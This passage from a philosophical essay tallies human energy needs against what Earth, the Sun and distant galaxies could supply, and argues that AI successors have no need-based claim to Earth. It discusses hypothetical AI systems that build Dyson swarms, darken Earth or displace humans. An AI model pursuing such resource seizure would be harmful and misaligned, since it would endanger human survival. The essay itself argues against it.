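Commenters under Yudkowsky's essay raised several objections to it. Arnault's charity goes to causes he chose, and an AI with a little generosity would have countless possible recipients besides humanity. A little care might also not be enough. If AI industry were taking Earth apart for materials, keeping people supplied with breathable air, food and shelter would take a lot of resources, and an AI willing to spend only a little on human survival would not provide them. It might also care in the wrong way, keeping people as pets or in conditions worse than death. One commenter added that an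 AI with a faint regard for humans would need far fewer resources to preserve them as software than to save the planet, so some version of humanity would survive but Earth would still be gone.

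## Comparing what humans need with what can be reached

In the 100-unit world, everyone's needs took up a tenth of the energy. To find the equivalent fraction for real people, we can measure both what they need and what is available in watts (joules per second). Energy suits this comparison because every human body and every computer runs on it, and people who have plenty of it can often make up for other shortages, for example by taking the salt out of seawater or extracting metal from poor ore.

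### How much energy people need

An adult who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.8 million joules. Over 86,400 seconds, that averages about 100 watts, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. A little over 8 billion people are alive, so human bodies together run on about 800 billion watts.

Real needs are higher, because people also need warmth, shelter and cooked food. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that foragers in the late Old Stone Age used about 5 gigajoules per person a year in food and cooking fuel, an average of about 160 watts. But foraging could feed less than 1% of the people now alive, and the rest depend on farms and industry.

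Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimate what a decent life takes today, starting from Rao and Min's list of material requirements. The list includes food and cold storage, housing at a comfortable temperature, clean water, clothes, hospitals, schools, phones, computers and transport. An item belongs on it only if it serves a basic need, does not stop other people from meeting theirs, and is either the only way to meet the need or the way that people around the world overwhelmingly prefer. This standard of need is far more generous than the one in Waldron's cases, where the need is thirst.

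Goldemberg and colleagues used a similar list in 1985 and estimated that a person needs 30 gigajoules a year, or 950 watts. Rao and colleagues, who studied India, Brazil and South Africa in 2019, estimated 12 to 24 gigajoules, or 380 to 760 watts. In Millward-Hopkins and colleagues' model, everyone alive in 2050 could live decently on over 60% less energy than the world now consumes, if efficient technology were rolled out on a massive scale and the rich cut their consumption deeply.

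Lists like these tend to produce low estimates, as Millward-Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge, because it is easier to forget an essential item than to count one twice. Comparisons between countries produce higher ones. A high score on the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, seems to require from 30 to more than 100 gigajoules per person a year, and the benefits of using more energy level off above 100 to 150 gigajoules. If all 8.2 billion people used 150 gigajoules a year, they would need 3.9 × 10¹³ watts in total.

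*Decent Living Gaps and Energy Needs Around the World* puts the energy needed for decent living worldwide at 156 exajoules (156 billion billion joules) a year after 2040, or about 5 × 10¹² watts. Building the necessary houses, roads and power lines would add a one-time requirement of 290 exajoules. Energy needs per person differ between countries by up to a factor of four.

According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, the world's total energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, 1.7% more than the year before. Dividing 6 × 10²⁰ joules by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or roughly 2,300 watts per person. About two-thirds of this energy is wasted as heat.

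Some of these figures count only the fuel and electricity that reach users, while others also count what power stations and refineries lose on the way. Present use also differs from need, since some people use far more than they need while others lack the basics. But the highest estimate is only about 50 times the lowest, a small difference compared with the gap between need and supply.

### From Earth's sunlight to the whole Sun

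The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. At Earth's distance d from the Sun (150 million kilometres), its light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, whose radius r is 6,370 kilometres, blocks a disc of area πr². The fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is therefore r²/4d², which is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

The sunlight reaching Earth is about 9,000 times present world energy use, 35,000 times the energy needed to give everyone a decent living standard, and 200,000 times the energy human bodies use. These are gross figures, which don't account for how much of that light people could use without overheating the planet or covering it in collectors.

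The Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much energy as the world now uses, so one second of its output would supply humanity for more than 600,000 years at the present rate. If a digital mind needed as much power as a person living decently, the Sun could support more than 70 trillion digital minds for every human alive. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, a digital mind needs less than a hundredth of what a human does, which would raise the number more than a hundredfold.

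Nobody can collect that light yet. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to build the kind of collector swarm that Yudkowsky pictures, known as a Dyson swarm, using the planet Mercury as raw material. If half its mass went into mirrors at roughly Mercury's distance from the Sun, they would have about 3.9 kilograms of material per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg think a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiff frame would do, so materials don't seem to be the obstacle.

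Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, is to ask what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. Readers who doubt those assumptions may also doubt that the swarm could be built. But a swarm that turned only 1% of the Sun's output into useful power would supply 200 billion times the power the world uses now.

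### The Milky Way and the galaxies beyond it

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts the Milky Way's total starlight at 4 × 10³⁷ watts, 100 billion times the Sun's output. There is a limit to how far anyone can travel beyond our own group of galaxies, however long they keep going.

The limit exists because space is expanding. The distance to a remote galaxy grows while a spacecraft, or even a beam of light, travels toward it. Gravity holds together the Solar System, the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies of our Local Group, but everything farther out is drifting away. Observations indicate that the expansion is speeding up. If it were not, light could go on passing new galaxies forever. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space and, in the standard model, doesn't thin out as space grows.

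A simplified calculation shows how this creates a boundary. According to Ord, in the long run distances between groups of galaxies will double every 12 billion years. On a fixed map showing galaxies at their present distances, a beam of light makes slower and slower progress, because the real space it has to cross keeps stretching. If space already grew at the long-run rate, the beam would cover 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, then half as much in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. These distances add up to 17.3 billion light years, so the beam would never get past that point. Space is now growing at a somewhat higher percentage rate, and the full calculation gives 16.5 billion light years.

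Cosmologists call this boundary our event horizon. Only a universe whose expansion accelerates has one, according to *The Expanding Universe* (2025), and most of the galaxies in the Hubble telescope's deepest images are already beyond ours. We see them by light that left them long ago, but nothing we send now will reach them.

Ord estimates that 20 billion galaxies lie within the boundary, about 5% of the 400 billion in the observable universe. Their combined starlight is about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, only as much as a billion Milky Ways would give, because the average galaxy is much fainter than ours.

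| | Watts | Compared with present world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | about one twenty-fourth |
| Decent living for everyone | 5 × 10¹² | about a quarter |
| Present world energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Everyone using 150 gigajoules a year | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 2 times |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 9,000 times |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 20 trillion times |
| Stars of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 2 trillion trillion times |
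| Stars of all reachable galaxies | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 billion trillion trillion times |

A civilisation might be able to get more energy than starlight provides. Ord points out that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. But about 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or very thin gas between the galaxies.

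Sending probes to all those galaxies might take surprisingly little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine 30-gram machines that could use local material to build copies of themselves and then larger equipment. The heaviest part of a launch would be the fuel for slowing down on arrival. In their most energy-intensive case, fusion-powered probes leave at 80% of the speed of light, two for every galaxy within range, and the launch uses about six hours of the power from a Dyson swarm. If each machine weighed 500 tonnes instead, the same launch would take 11,400 years of the swarm's power, which is still very short compared with the journey.

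### Slower ships and weaker technology

The number of reachable galaxies depends heavily on speed. A ship that maintains a tenth of the speed of light gets a tenth as far as light does, and because volume grows with the cube of distance, it can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies. This reduces Ord's figure from 20 billion to 20 million.

Armstrong and Sandberg get lower numbers than this rule implies. They estimate that probes could reach 4.1 billion galaxies if launched at 99% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%. At 50%, the rule gives 2.5 billion, about 20 times their figure. Most of the difference arises because they assume the probes coast. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe, and at this launch speed it covers only about half the distance it would if it stopped along the way to build up speed again. The rest arises because they count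 only bright galaxies.

Much slower or shorter journeys could still reach large supplies. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) estimates that about 500 galaxies like the Milky Way lie within a billion years' travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Loeb (2018), in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, suggests moving to a cluster of galaxies, which holds about as much matter as a thousand Milky Ways. The centre of the nearest cluster, Virgo, is about 50 million light years away, so the trip would take 5 billion years at 1% of the speed of light.

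*Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018) proposes bringing the stars here instead. A civilisation would surround each star with collectors and use the star's own energy to move it. Moving stars at up to a tenth of the speed of light could multiply the starlight available in the Local Group 30 billion years from now by several thousand. Loeb objects that no known technology can move a star. Even if Loeb is right and nobody leaves the Local Group, it still contains the whole Milky Way.

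More pessimistically, self-replicating probes may not work over long distances. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that errors build up in any self-replicating machine whose parts have limited accuracy, until the probes break down. The galaxy might then contain many advanced civilisations, each surrounded by only a small sphere of its own probes. If the argument is sound, the distant galaxies and probably most of the Milky Way are out of reach. The problem is less serious within the Solar System, where engineers could inspect the machines and replace faulty ones.

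If technology never gets beyond the Solar System, the supply is smaller by a factor of about 10²⁰ than it would be with all reachable galaxies, but the Sun's output alone is still about 20 trillion times present world energy use.

The cosmology could also be wrong, though that would not change the Sun's output today. Ord's figures assume that the density of dark energy never changes, and he notes that measurements fit this assumption to within about 10% but don't rule out alternatives. If the expansion stopped accelerating, the boundary would disappear and more galaxies would come within reach. If dark energy grew stronger, it would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, leaving a civilisation much less time than Ord assumes.

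### Other civilisations

Other civilisations may already have claimed some of the reachable galaxies. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) models two civilisations that spread at the same speed, with each galaxy going to whichever arrives first. In one example, humans set out just as they see the other civilisation begin to expand, 3 billion light years away. Because that light took so long to reach them, the other civilisation already has a long head start.

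As the latecomer, humanity would get a share of territory that depends on how fast both sides can travel. Olson's formula implies that at 30% of the speed of light, humans would get about 55% of the territory they could have had alone. Their share falls to 27% at a speed of 60%, to 6% at 90% and to 0.6% at 99%, though even 0.6% would be more than 100 million galaxies. Faster ships help the side that started first, because it has used them for longer. Below about 8% of the speed of light, the two would never meet, since the expansion of space would keep them apart. Two rivals in different parts of the sky could surround humans completely.

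Nobody knows how common expanding civilisations are. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one travelling at half the speed of light, with a two-billion-year head start, could already have reached us from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. We see no sign that any has, which suggests that they are rare.

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, draws a less reassuring conclusion from the same silence. If expanding civilisations were very common, one of them would have taken over our galaxy before humans evolved. But Olson also applies the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that treats our own existence as evidence for theories on which more beings like us ever exist, and this raises his estimate of how common such civilisations are. His formulas then imply that, in expectation, other civilisations already occupy about half the universe. On this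 reasoning, if they spread at half the speed of light, the chance that at least one is visible from here is seven in eight, although searches had found none when he wrote. Even if he is right, losing half of the distant galaxies would not practically affect whether humans have enough.

The harder case is a civilisation that already controls our neighbourhood. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that older civilisations may have claimed large regions and gone dormant. Computing takes less energy in a colder universe, so they may be waiting for space to cool. A billion years' lead would have been enough to dominate our supercluster. Such owners might cap the technology of any young civilisation, and could keep both humans and digital minds from using the Sun. The idea is speculative, and it gives AI successors no special claim on Earth,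 because the owners would be limiting everyone. Still, it shows that the supply of resources depends on who claims them first as well as on physics.

### Which assumptions matter

Uncertainty about ship speeds, dark energy, the number of galaxies or distant rivals has almost no effect on whether humans have enough, because a civilisation confined to the Solar System would have far more energy than humans need. The definition of need also makes little difference. If people came to regard a thousand times today's energy use as the minimum for a decent life, the present population would still need only about one part in 20 billion of the Sun's output.

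The conclusion would be in doubt if industry never expanded beyond Earth. Humans and digital minds would then have to share an energy supply at least 2 billion times smaller than the Sun's output, and limits on land and waste heat would reduce it further. Earth receives 9,000 times as much energy in sunlight as people now use, but enough industrial growth could use up that margin.

The number of claimants also matters. However large the Sun's output, enough new digital minds could need all of it. The shortage would then come from their needs, since humans' needs would be no larger than before. The need may also be for something other than energy. People need breathable air, fertile soil and a tolerable climate, and Earth is the only place known to have them.

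### Time, place and control

The supplies in the table are not all available at the same time. Nobody today can use the Sun's entire output, and the galaxies are much farther off. Ord calculates that even something moving at the speed of light would take 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within range, so they cannot help anyone who is short of energy this century.

The table also adds up supplies from very different places. Energy collected in another galaxy would mostly have to be used there. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that if a civilisation spreads at more than about 26% of the speed of light, most of its final territory can never send a signal home. Near the speed of light, the proportion approaches seven-eighths. Colonies that cannot send a signal home cannot send energy either, so people on Earth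 could not use their resources.

Distant resources relieve pressure on Earth only if those who need them can move, and digital minds could move far more easily than humans. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that if engineers could copy a human brain into a computer and store data as densely as physics seems to allow, one gram of diamond could hold the population of Britain along with roughly all the world's data. Ord observes that long voyages would be particularly difficult for people with bodies. This favours the human claim to Earth, because digital minds that can live almost anywhere with power and cooling need the planet less than people, who can live hardly anywhere else.

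Finally, a large supply does not help people if someone else controls it. A Dyson swarm would leave Earth dark unless its owner left a gap for sunlight, which Yudkowsky doubts an indifferent AI would do. This would happen even as the Solar System's usable energy reached its highest level ever. The owner could also leave digital minds in need by refusing them power, like the hoarders in the 100-unit world.

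## Checking for scarcity on Earth itself

The Sun gives off 20 trillion times as much energy as the world uses, but Earth's size is fixed. If humans and AI successors both had to live here, their needs could conflict however rich the rest of the Solar System was, just as a city can run out of building land in a half-empty country. Whether they would depends on how tight Earth's limits are and on who has to live within them.

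### Land, sunlight and living things

Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. Farms occupy roughly a third of it, and forest, desert, mountains and ice cover most of the rest. Averaged over the year, day and night, a square metre of the planet's surface receives about 185 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert a fifth of this into electricity would yield 37 watts per square metre. Panels covering an area the size of Spain, a third of 1% of the land, could match the world's present energy use, and panels covering an area the size of Greece could supply the energy for everyone to live decently.

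Larger ambitions would take up far more land. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman imagines harvesting 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. That would give every person about a million watts, enough to run 50,000 computers that each matched a human brain in both ability and power use, about 20 watts. But at 37 watts per square metre, even the 5% harvest would need almost twice the Earth's land area. Shulman assumes very efficient panels, but even at 40% efficiency they would cover nine-tenths of the land, leaving little room for fields, forests or towns unless engineers floated some of them on the sea.

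Living things need only a small share of the sunlight reaching Earth, but they need it where they grow. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, estimates that photosynthesis on land and in the sea stores energy at about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, which is seven times present human energy use and less than a thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth. People depend on photosynthesis for all their food and for the oxygen in the air.

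### How much heat Earth can shed

Almost all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, and a planet surrounded by vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, which averages 238 watts per square metre of its surface. To keep a steady temperature, it must radiate the same amount back into space. If machines add heat from another source, the planet warms until it radiates that heat as well.

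Suppose people and digital minds together released 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts on Earth from sources other than the sunlight the planet already absorbs, such as nuclear reactors, fossil fuels, or orbiting collectors that beamed power down. This is 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth and about 90 times present world energy use. Spread over Earth's surface area of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, it would add about 3.3 watts per square metre.

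The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives a first estimate of the warming. An object's radiated power rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so 1% more power requires only about a quarter of 1% more temperature. The extra 3.3 watts is 1.4% of 238, so Earth's temperature would have to rise by about 0.35%. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), so it would warm by about 0.9 °C before feedbacks. The final figure would be higher because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight.

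Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate that human activity since 1750 has added a net 3.10 watts per square metre to Earth's energy balance. Long-lived greenhouse gases alone add 3.58, but air pollution offsets part of this by reflecting sunlight. Releasing 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts of waste heat, or about 3.3 watts per square metre, would roughly double the human effect. Human-caused warming had reached 1.37 °C by 2025, and the planet has not yet fully warmed in response, because the oceans are still taking up heat. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. If waste heat acts in the same way, this release would eventually add about 2.5 °C to whatever warming greenhouse gases cause.

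The extra heating from waste heat stops when the machines stop, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. But a population that lived on those machines could not switch them off.

Present waste heat is tiny by comparison, about 0.04 watts per square metre according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024). The earlier *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* put it at 0.028 worldwide, 0.39 over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. In one scenario for 2100, the global average rises to 0.19, and climate models show continental-scale warming of 0.4 to 0.9 °C. The release imagined here, 3.3 watts per square metre, would be 17 times that average. Slides presenting the same work give the Netherlands 4.2 as early as 2005. A small country can release that much because wind carries the heat beyond its borders, but the planet as a whole can't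 shed heat that way.

Freitas estimated that Earth could tolerate at most about 10¹⁵ watts of added heat, or 100 kilowatts each for 10 billion people, and reported speculation by climatologists that twice as much might melt the polar ice caps. He did not account for changes in greenhouse gases, so the warming they have caused since then has lowered the limit below his estimate.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets a much higher limit, the point at which waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Its method implies about 860 extra watts per square metre, or 4.4 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. Humans and most other life would be dead long before that, but machines might survive, since many chips already run at temperatures that would kill a person. This limit is about 440 times the one Freitas proposed, so successors could use roughly that many times more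 energy on Earth if they did not mind making it uninhabitable. Giving up that much energy to keep Earth habitable would be a large sacrifice, which gives successors a motive to displace humans but does not show that they need the extra energy.

Two methods might ease the heat limit. One is to use only sunlight that falls on Earth anyway. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) describes solar and wind power for computing as thermodynamically safe because they merely redirect heat that the planet already receives. This is right for panels on dark surfaces such as the sea, but not for panels on bright desert. If sand reflects 40% of sunlight and a panel reflects only 10%, the panel absorbs 30 more units out of every 100 units of sunlight than the sand would, while producing about 20 units of electricity. Covering the deserts with panels would therefore warm the planet too.

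The other method is to shade the planet. Freitas dismisses giant sunscreens in orbit because he thinks they would devastate photosynthesis. That seems too strong for small amounts of shade, since dimming the Sun by 1.4% would cancel the 3.3 watts. Shulman's lower harvest would require dimming of about 8% if its 10¹⁶ watts came from outside Earth, and plants would then lose a good deal of light to offset the machines' heat.

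Earth can therefore be scarce even if the cosmos is not, in the sense that its limits would stop industry from growing here indefinitely. But it could still meet the needs of a very large population. A decent life takes about 600 watts per person. If people would tolerate at most a tenth of the heat release imagined above, or 1.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, that would support 280 billion people or digital minds at 600 watts each. Digital minds that needed a hundredth as much, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example, could number in the tens of trillions. Needs would go unmet only if the population were even larger, or very wasteful, and all of it were on Earth.

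### Who has nowhere else to go

Nobody has lived away from Earth without supplies from it. Humans need air at the right pressure, food that grows in soil or something like it, protection from radiation and probably gravity close to Earth's. No other known place already provides all of these.

Digital minds need matter, energy and cooling, and space has more of all three. A solar panel near Earth but outside its shadow receives 1,361 watts per square metre with no nights or clouds, more than seven times the average on the ground. Cooling is difficult even though space is cold, because a vacuum carries no heat away and a computer there has to radiate its heat, as Earth does. Still, a flat radiator at 27 °C gives off about 460 watts per square metre from each side. One kilowatt of computing would need roughly 4 square metres of solar panel and a little over 1 square metre of radiator kept edge-on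 to the Sun. Shulman says in the interview that the rest of the Solar System has about 2 billion times Earth's capacity to shed heat, and that there is little reason for computer chips to be on Earth. *Waste Heat and Habitability* also considers moving industry off the planet as a way past the heat limit.

Humans have "no practicable choice" but to live on Earth, so they meet Waldron's condition more fully than any group he discusses. He argues that many of the Jews who settled in Palestine may once have had other choices, but that their descendants have nowhere to return to. He concludes that driving them out of Israel would be "catastrophically unjust", whatever one thinks of the original settlement. Humans likewise have nowhere off the planet to return to.

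Once machines can build computers in space, digital minds do not meet the condition. They would resemble the settlers who live within a day's walk of a state that would take them in, but their journey would be even easier, because engineers could send a mind's software by radio and start it on a computer in space. Before such computers exist, a digital mind in a data centre on Earth could meet the condition, because it would be as stuck as the children beside the Gs' waterhole. Even then, it could claim only a share of Earth's resources, and only until it could move.

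Successors might argue that they need Earth in particular because their power stations, chip factories and data centres are already here. Leaving these behind would be expensive, but successors that can survive the move do not need to stay. The expense might oblige humans to give them time to move, or even to help pay, since humans built them here.

Even a Dyson sphere that needs a great deal of material would not force anyone to mine Earth. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studies a partial sphere of silicon solar cells a little over twice as far from the Sun as Earth is. It would require 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about a fiftieth of Earth's mass. Mercury, which Armstrong and Sandberg would use for their thinner and much closer collectors, does not contain that much silicon, but Venus probably contains about five times that amount, if its composition is like Earth's.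 The digital minds could also live on a far smaller sphere.

A digital mind might also earn its living by working for people on Earth. Signals take a few thousandths of a second to reach a satellite in low orbit, so it could do most of this work from a computer in orbit.

Bodies and attachments like ours are harder to set aside. Someone might copy a human brain into a computer, and the resulting mind might love the valley where its original grew up. Other minds might spend decades in robot bodies among human neighbours. Waldron treats attachment as a serious reason for letting people keep what they hold, and nothing in his reasoning restricts it to biological creatures. He quotes Hume's remark that we are most reluctant to part with what we have long used, but "can easily live without possessions, which we never have enjoy'd". Most digital minds, and any created in space, would be in that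 second position towards Earth, but the copied brain would not.

But even a strong attachment to a place is a poor reason to displace humans. Someone who loves a valley loves it with its trees, its weather and often its people, so destroying those would destroy much of what they love. The mind's attachment would support a claim to live there or visit on fair terms. An engineer could build billions of minds that were miserable anywhere but Earth. That would create a real shortage of places on Earth, but the engineer would have chosen to create it, as with the mind built to suffer without 95 of the world's 100 units of energy.

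### Moving the humans instead

An advocate for successors could argue from the same abundance that humans could move to large rotating habitats, with artificial gravity, farms and lakes, and leave Earth to whoever could make better use of it. Energy would not be a serious obstacle. Lifting a 60-kilogram person out of Earth's gravity takes at least 3.8 billion joules. Lifting everyone alive would take 31 exajoules, or 5% of the world's yearly energy supply. If ships and luggage made the mass a hundred times greater, the total would be about five years' supply, which even a small Dyson swarm could easily provide.

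Building somewhere worth going to is the difficult part. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona with its own farm, small rainforest and miniature ocean, to see whether they could live there for two years without outside supplies. They were often hungry, and after 16 months the oxygen had fallen so low that managers had to pump more in. This happened on Earth, with help just outside. Much better technology might solve these problems, but humans would depend on it to survive, while digital minds would need only more of the hardware they already run on.

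If the habitats worked perfectly, the argument would undermine its own premise. If space can support billions of humans with their forests and farms, it can also support digital minds, which need less and can travel by radio. The successors would then have somewhere else to go, and their claim on Earth would no longer rest on need. They could say only that Earth would be more useful to them than to us, which the Fs could have said about the Gs' waterhole before the drought.

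The successors might answer that humans would lose nothing important, since a good habitat would meet all their needs. But attachment to place also matters. Waldron discusses the legal scholar Margaret Radin, who observes that people feel some possessions are almost part of themselves and argues that the law should take this into account. He also draws on John Locke's idea that people gain a claim to what they have mixed their labour with. Waldron says these arguments are most convincing when the holder was there first, because the attachment did not grow at anyone else's expense. Humans were on Earth before machines, so they meet this condition.

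Waldron's other views complicate his support for this argument. He calls his outlook cosmopolitan, stresses how much of human history consists of migration, and regards claims based on prehistoric first occupancy as absurd. He might wonder why New Zealanders, whose ancestors crossed the world, could not travel a short way through space. But those ancestors stayed on one planet, with the same air and gravity, and most human migration left people behind to look after the old country, whereas moving everyone off Earth would leave nobody to look after it.

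Philosophers who write about territory offer reasons that depend less on sentiment. Anna Stilz, for example, argues that people have a right of occupancy because they build their work, friendships and worship around a particular place, and removing them wrecks plans they had good reason to make. If they have also governed themselves there, they lose a political community as well as their homes. Equally good land elsewhere would not replace these things.

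Two Pacific islands mined for phosphate, Banaba and Nauru, are real cases. In 1945 the British colonial authorities moved most of the people of Banaba about 2,000 kilometres to Rabi in Fiji, which they had bought with the islanders' own mining royalties. Mining continued on Banaba until 1979 and stripped most of its surface. The resettlement is uncomfortably close to what the advocate proposes, since the people received a habitable island and the company got the minerals. In the early 1960s the Australian government offered to resettle the people of Nauru on Curtis Island, off the coast of Queensland. They refused in 1964, largely because they would have become Australians instead of a self-governing people, and Nauru became independent four years later.

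Relocation need not be an injustice, as the case of Tuvalu shows. Rising seas threaten the country, and under a treaty that took effect in 2024, up to 280 Tuvaluans a year may move to Australia, which also recognises that Tuvalu will remain a state despite sea-level rise. Applications for the first ballot, in 2025, covered most of the population, so people can be attached to a place and still want the option to leave. Tuvaluans can refuse to go, those who leave may come back, and their country does not pass to Australia. Many humans might accept a similar offer of homes in space, and nobody would be displaced.

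If digital minds could not survive away from Earth, and humans could live well elsewhere, it would be hard to argue that our attachment to Earth outweighed their lives. Governments move villages for weaker reasons, such as building dams. But the facts about who can live where are nearly the opposite. Removal would also be hard to undo, because people's claim to lost land can fade with their attachment to it. Waldron adds that when victims can foresee this, their despair may make the original wrong worse.

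Habitats would also put humans in a weaker position than they are in now. Air on Earth comes from a biosphere that no one operates, but someone has to run a habitat's air supply. People living in a successor's habitat would depend on that successor to breathe. Even a comfortable habitat would therefore amount to displacement if humans did not control it.

### Taking the Sun

Successors could also drive humans out without landing on Earth, by taking its sunlight. Yudkowsky's closed Dyson swarm is the simplest example. If the swarm were inside Earth's orbit, the planet would keep some warmth, because the collectors would give off the energy they used as infrared radiation, and roughly as many watts as before would reach Earth. But plants cannot grow on infrared, so the food supply would fail.

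A swarm farther out would let sunlight through but heat the planet. Peters finds that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar cells only if the sphere lay beyond Earth's orbit, and that Earth would still get hotter because the warm sphere would radiate some of its heat inward. A rough calculation for a complete black shell at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun gives about 300 watts of extra infrared on every square metre of Earth, more than the planet now absorbs from sunlight. The partial sphere would generate 4% of the Sun's output, 800 billion times present world energy use, and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. That would still be as serious as severe climate change, and Peters says that people would need some way to control the planet's temperature. Even so, the result suggests that successors could have enormous amounts of power without making Earth uninhabitable, if they took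 the trouble.

Taking the Sun apart would be more drastic. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay posted online, concludes that advanced AI will probably turn at least half of the Sun into machines within 10,000 years, because computers need matter as well as power and the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. Competing AI systems would each want the material before their rivals got it. A single AI in control could reason that it might later turn the machines into something else, whereas hydrogen that burns in the Sun is gone for good.

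The 10,000-year timescale is doubtful. One commenter under the essay estimated that pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 20 million years. Doing it in 10,000 years would require around 2,000 times the Sun's present output, or perhaps half that, since the Sun's internal heat would supply some of the energy. If the machines lost only a thousandth of the larger figure as heat, they would give off twice as much energy as the Sun does now, and Earth would overheat long before it lost its sunlight.

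Commenters mainly disputed whether anyone should dismantle the Sun. Some were horrified, and one doubted that a majority would ever vote for it. Another replied that leaving the Sun alone is also horrifying, because it wastes more resources than anyone has ever wasted. This commenter estimated that a two-year delay would put 200 galaxies, or 0.00000004% of the total, out of reach, but that percentage of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies is 8. It is also unclear why sparing the Sun would cause any delay, since a civilisation could launch its probes with a little sunlight and build its large industries around other stars.

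Successors would lose far more by sparing the Sun than by leaving a gap in a swarm, which takes less than a billionth of the light. They would give up most of the matter nearby. However large that loss, they would not have to break up the Sun to live, because its light could support trillions of digital minds for every human alive.

Several commenters looked for a compromise. One suggested that successors could light Earth with a lamp that looked and felt like the Sun but used less than a billionth of its output. Another proposed removing two-thirds of the Sun's mass and adding mirrors to keep Earth bright, because a smaller star burns its fuel so slowly that it could last for trillions of years. Either plan might meet human needs, but humans would depend on whoever controlled the lamp or the mirrors, who could cut off their light. Humans might accept such a plan one day, since the Sun is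 brightening and will make Earth too hot for them in about a billion years. Successors could offer it, but they could not use need to justify imposing it, because they would have the rest of the Solar System to live on.

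## Checking for scarcity before industry leaves Earth

Any claim of scarcity needs a date, because supplies only help those who can reach them in time. A Dyson swarm that might exist in fifty years cannot run a digital mind that will lose its power next week. The test is whether the supplies that people and digital minds can reach before their unmet needs become fatal are enough for all of them. There may be too little in one decade and enough in the next.

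An advocate for AI successors has the best chance of finding real scarcity in the early period, after AI with claims of its own arrives but before large-scale industry works off Earth. During that period, humans and digital minds would all have to live on what Earth's power stations, mines and factories can produce, because the digital minds could not yet use the rest of the Solar System instead.

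### Data centres and households in 2026

Computers already compete with people for electricity in some places. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and use, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres accounted for 1.7% of that. The IEA expects their share to be around 3% by 2030.

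Those shares are small, but data centres cluster in certain places. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) use shipments of servers and chips, and the power each device draws, to estimate that data centres took 4.7% of American electricity in 2024 and will take 11.8% (range 9.5 to 15.3%) in 2030. In Ireland, data centres' share of metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 23% in 2025, compared with 28% for all homes, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO 2026).

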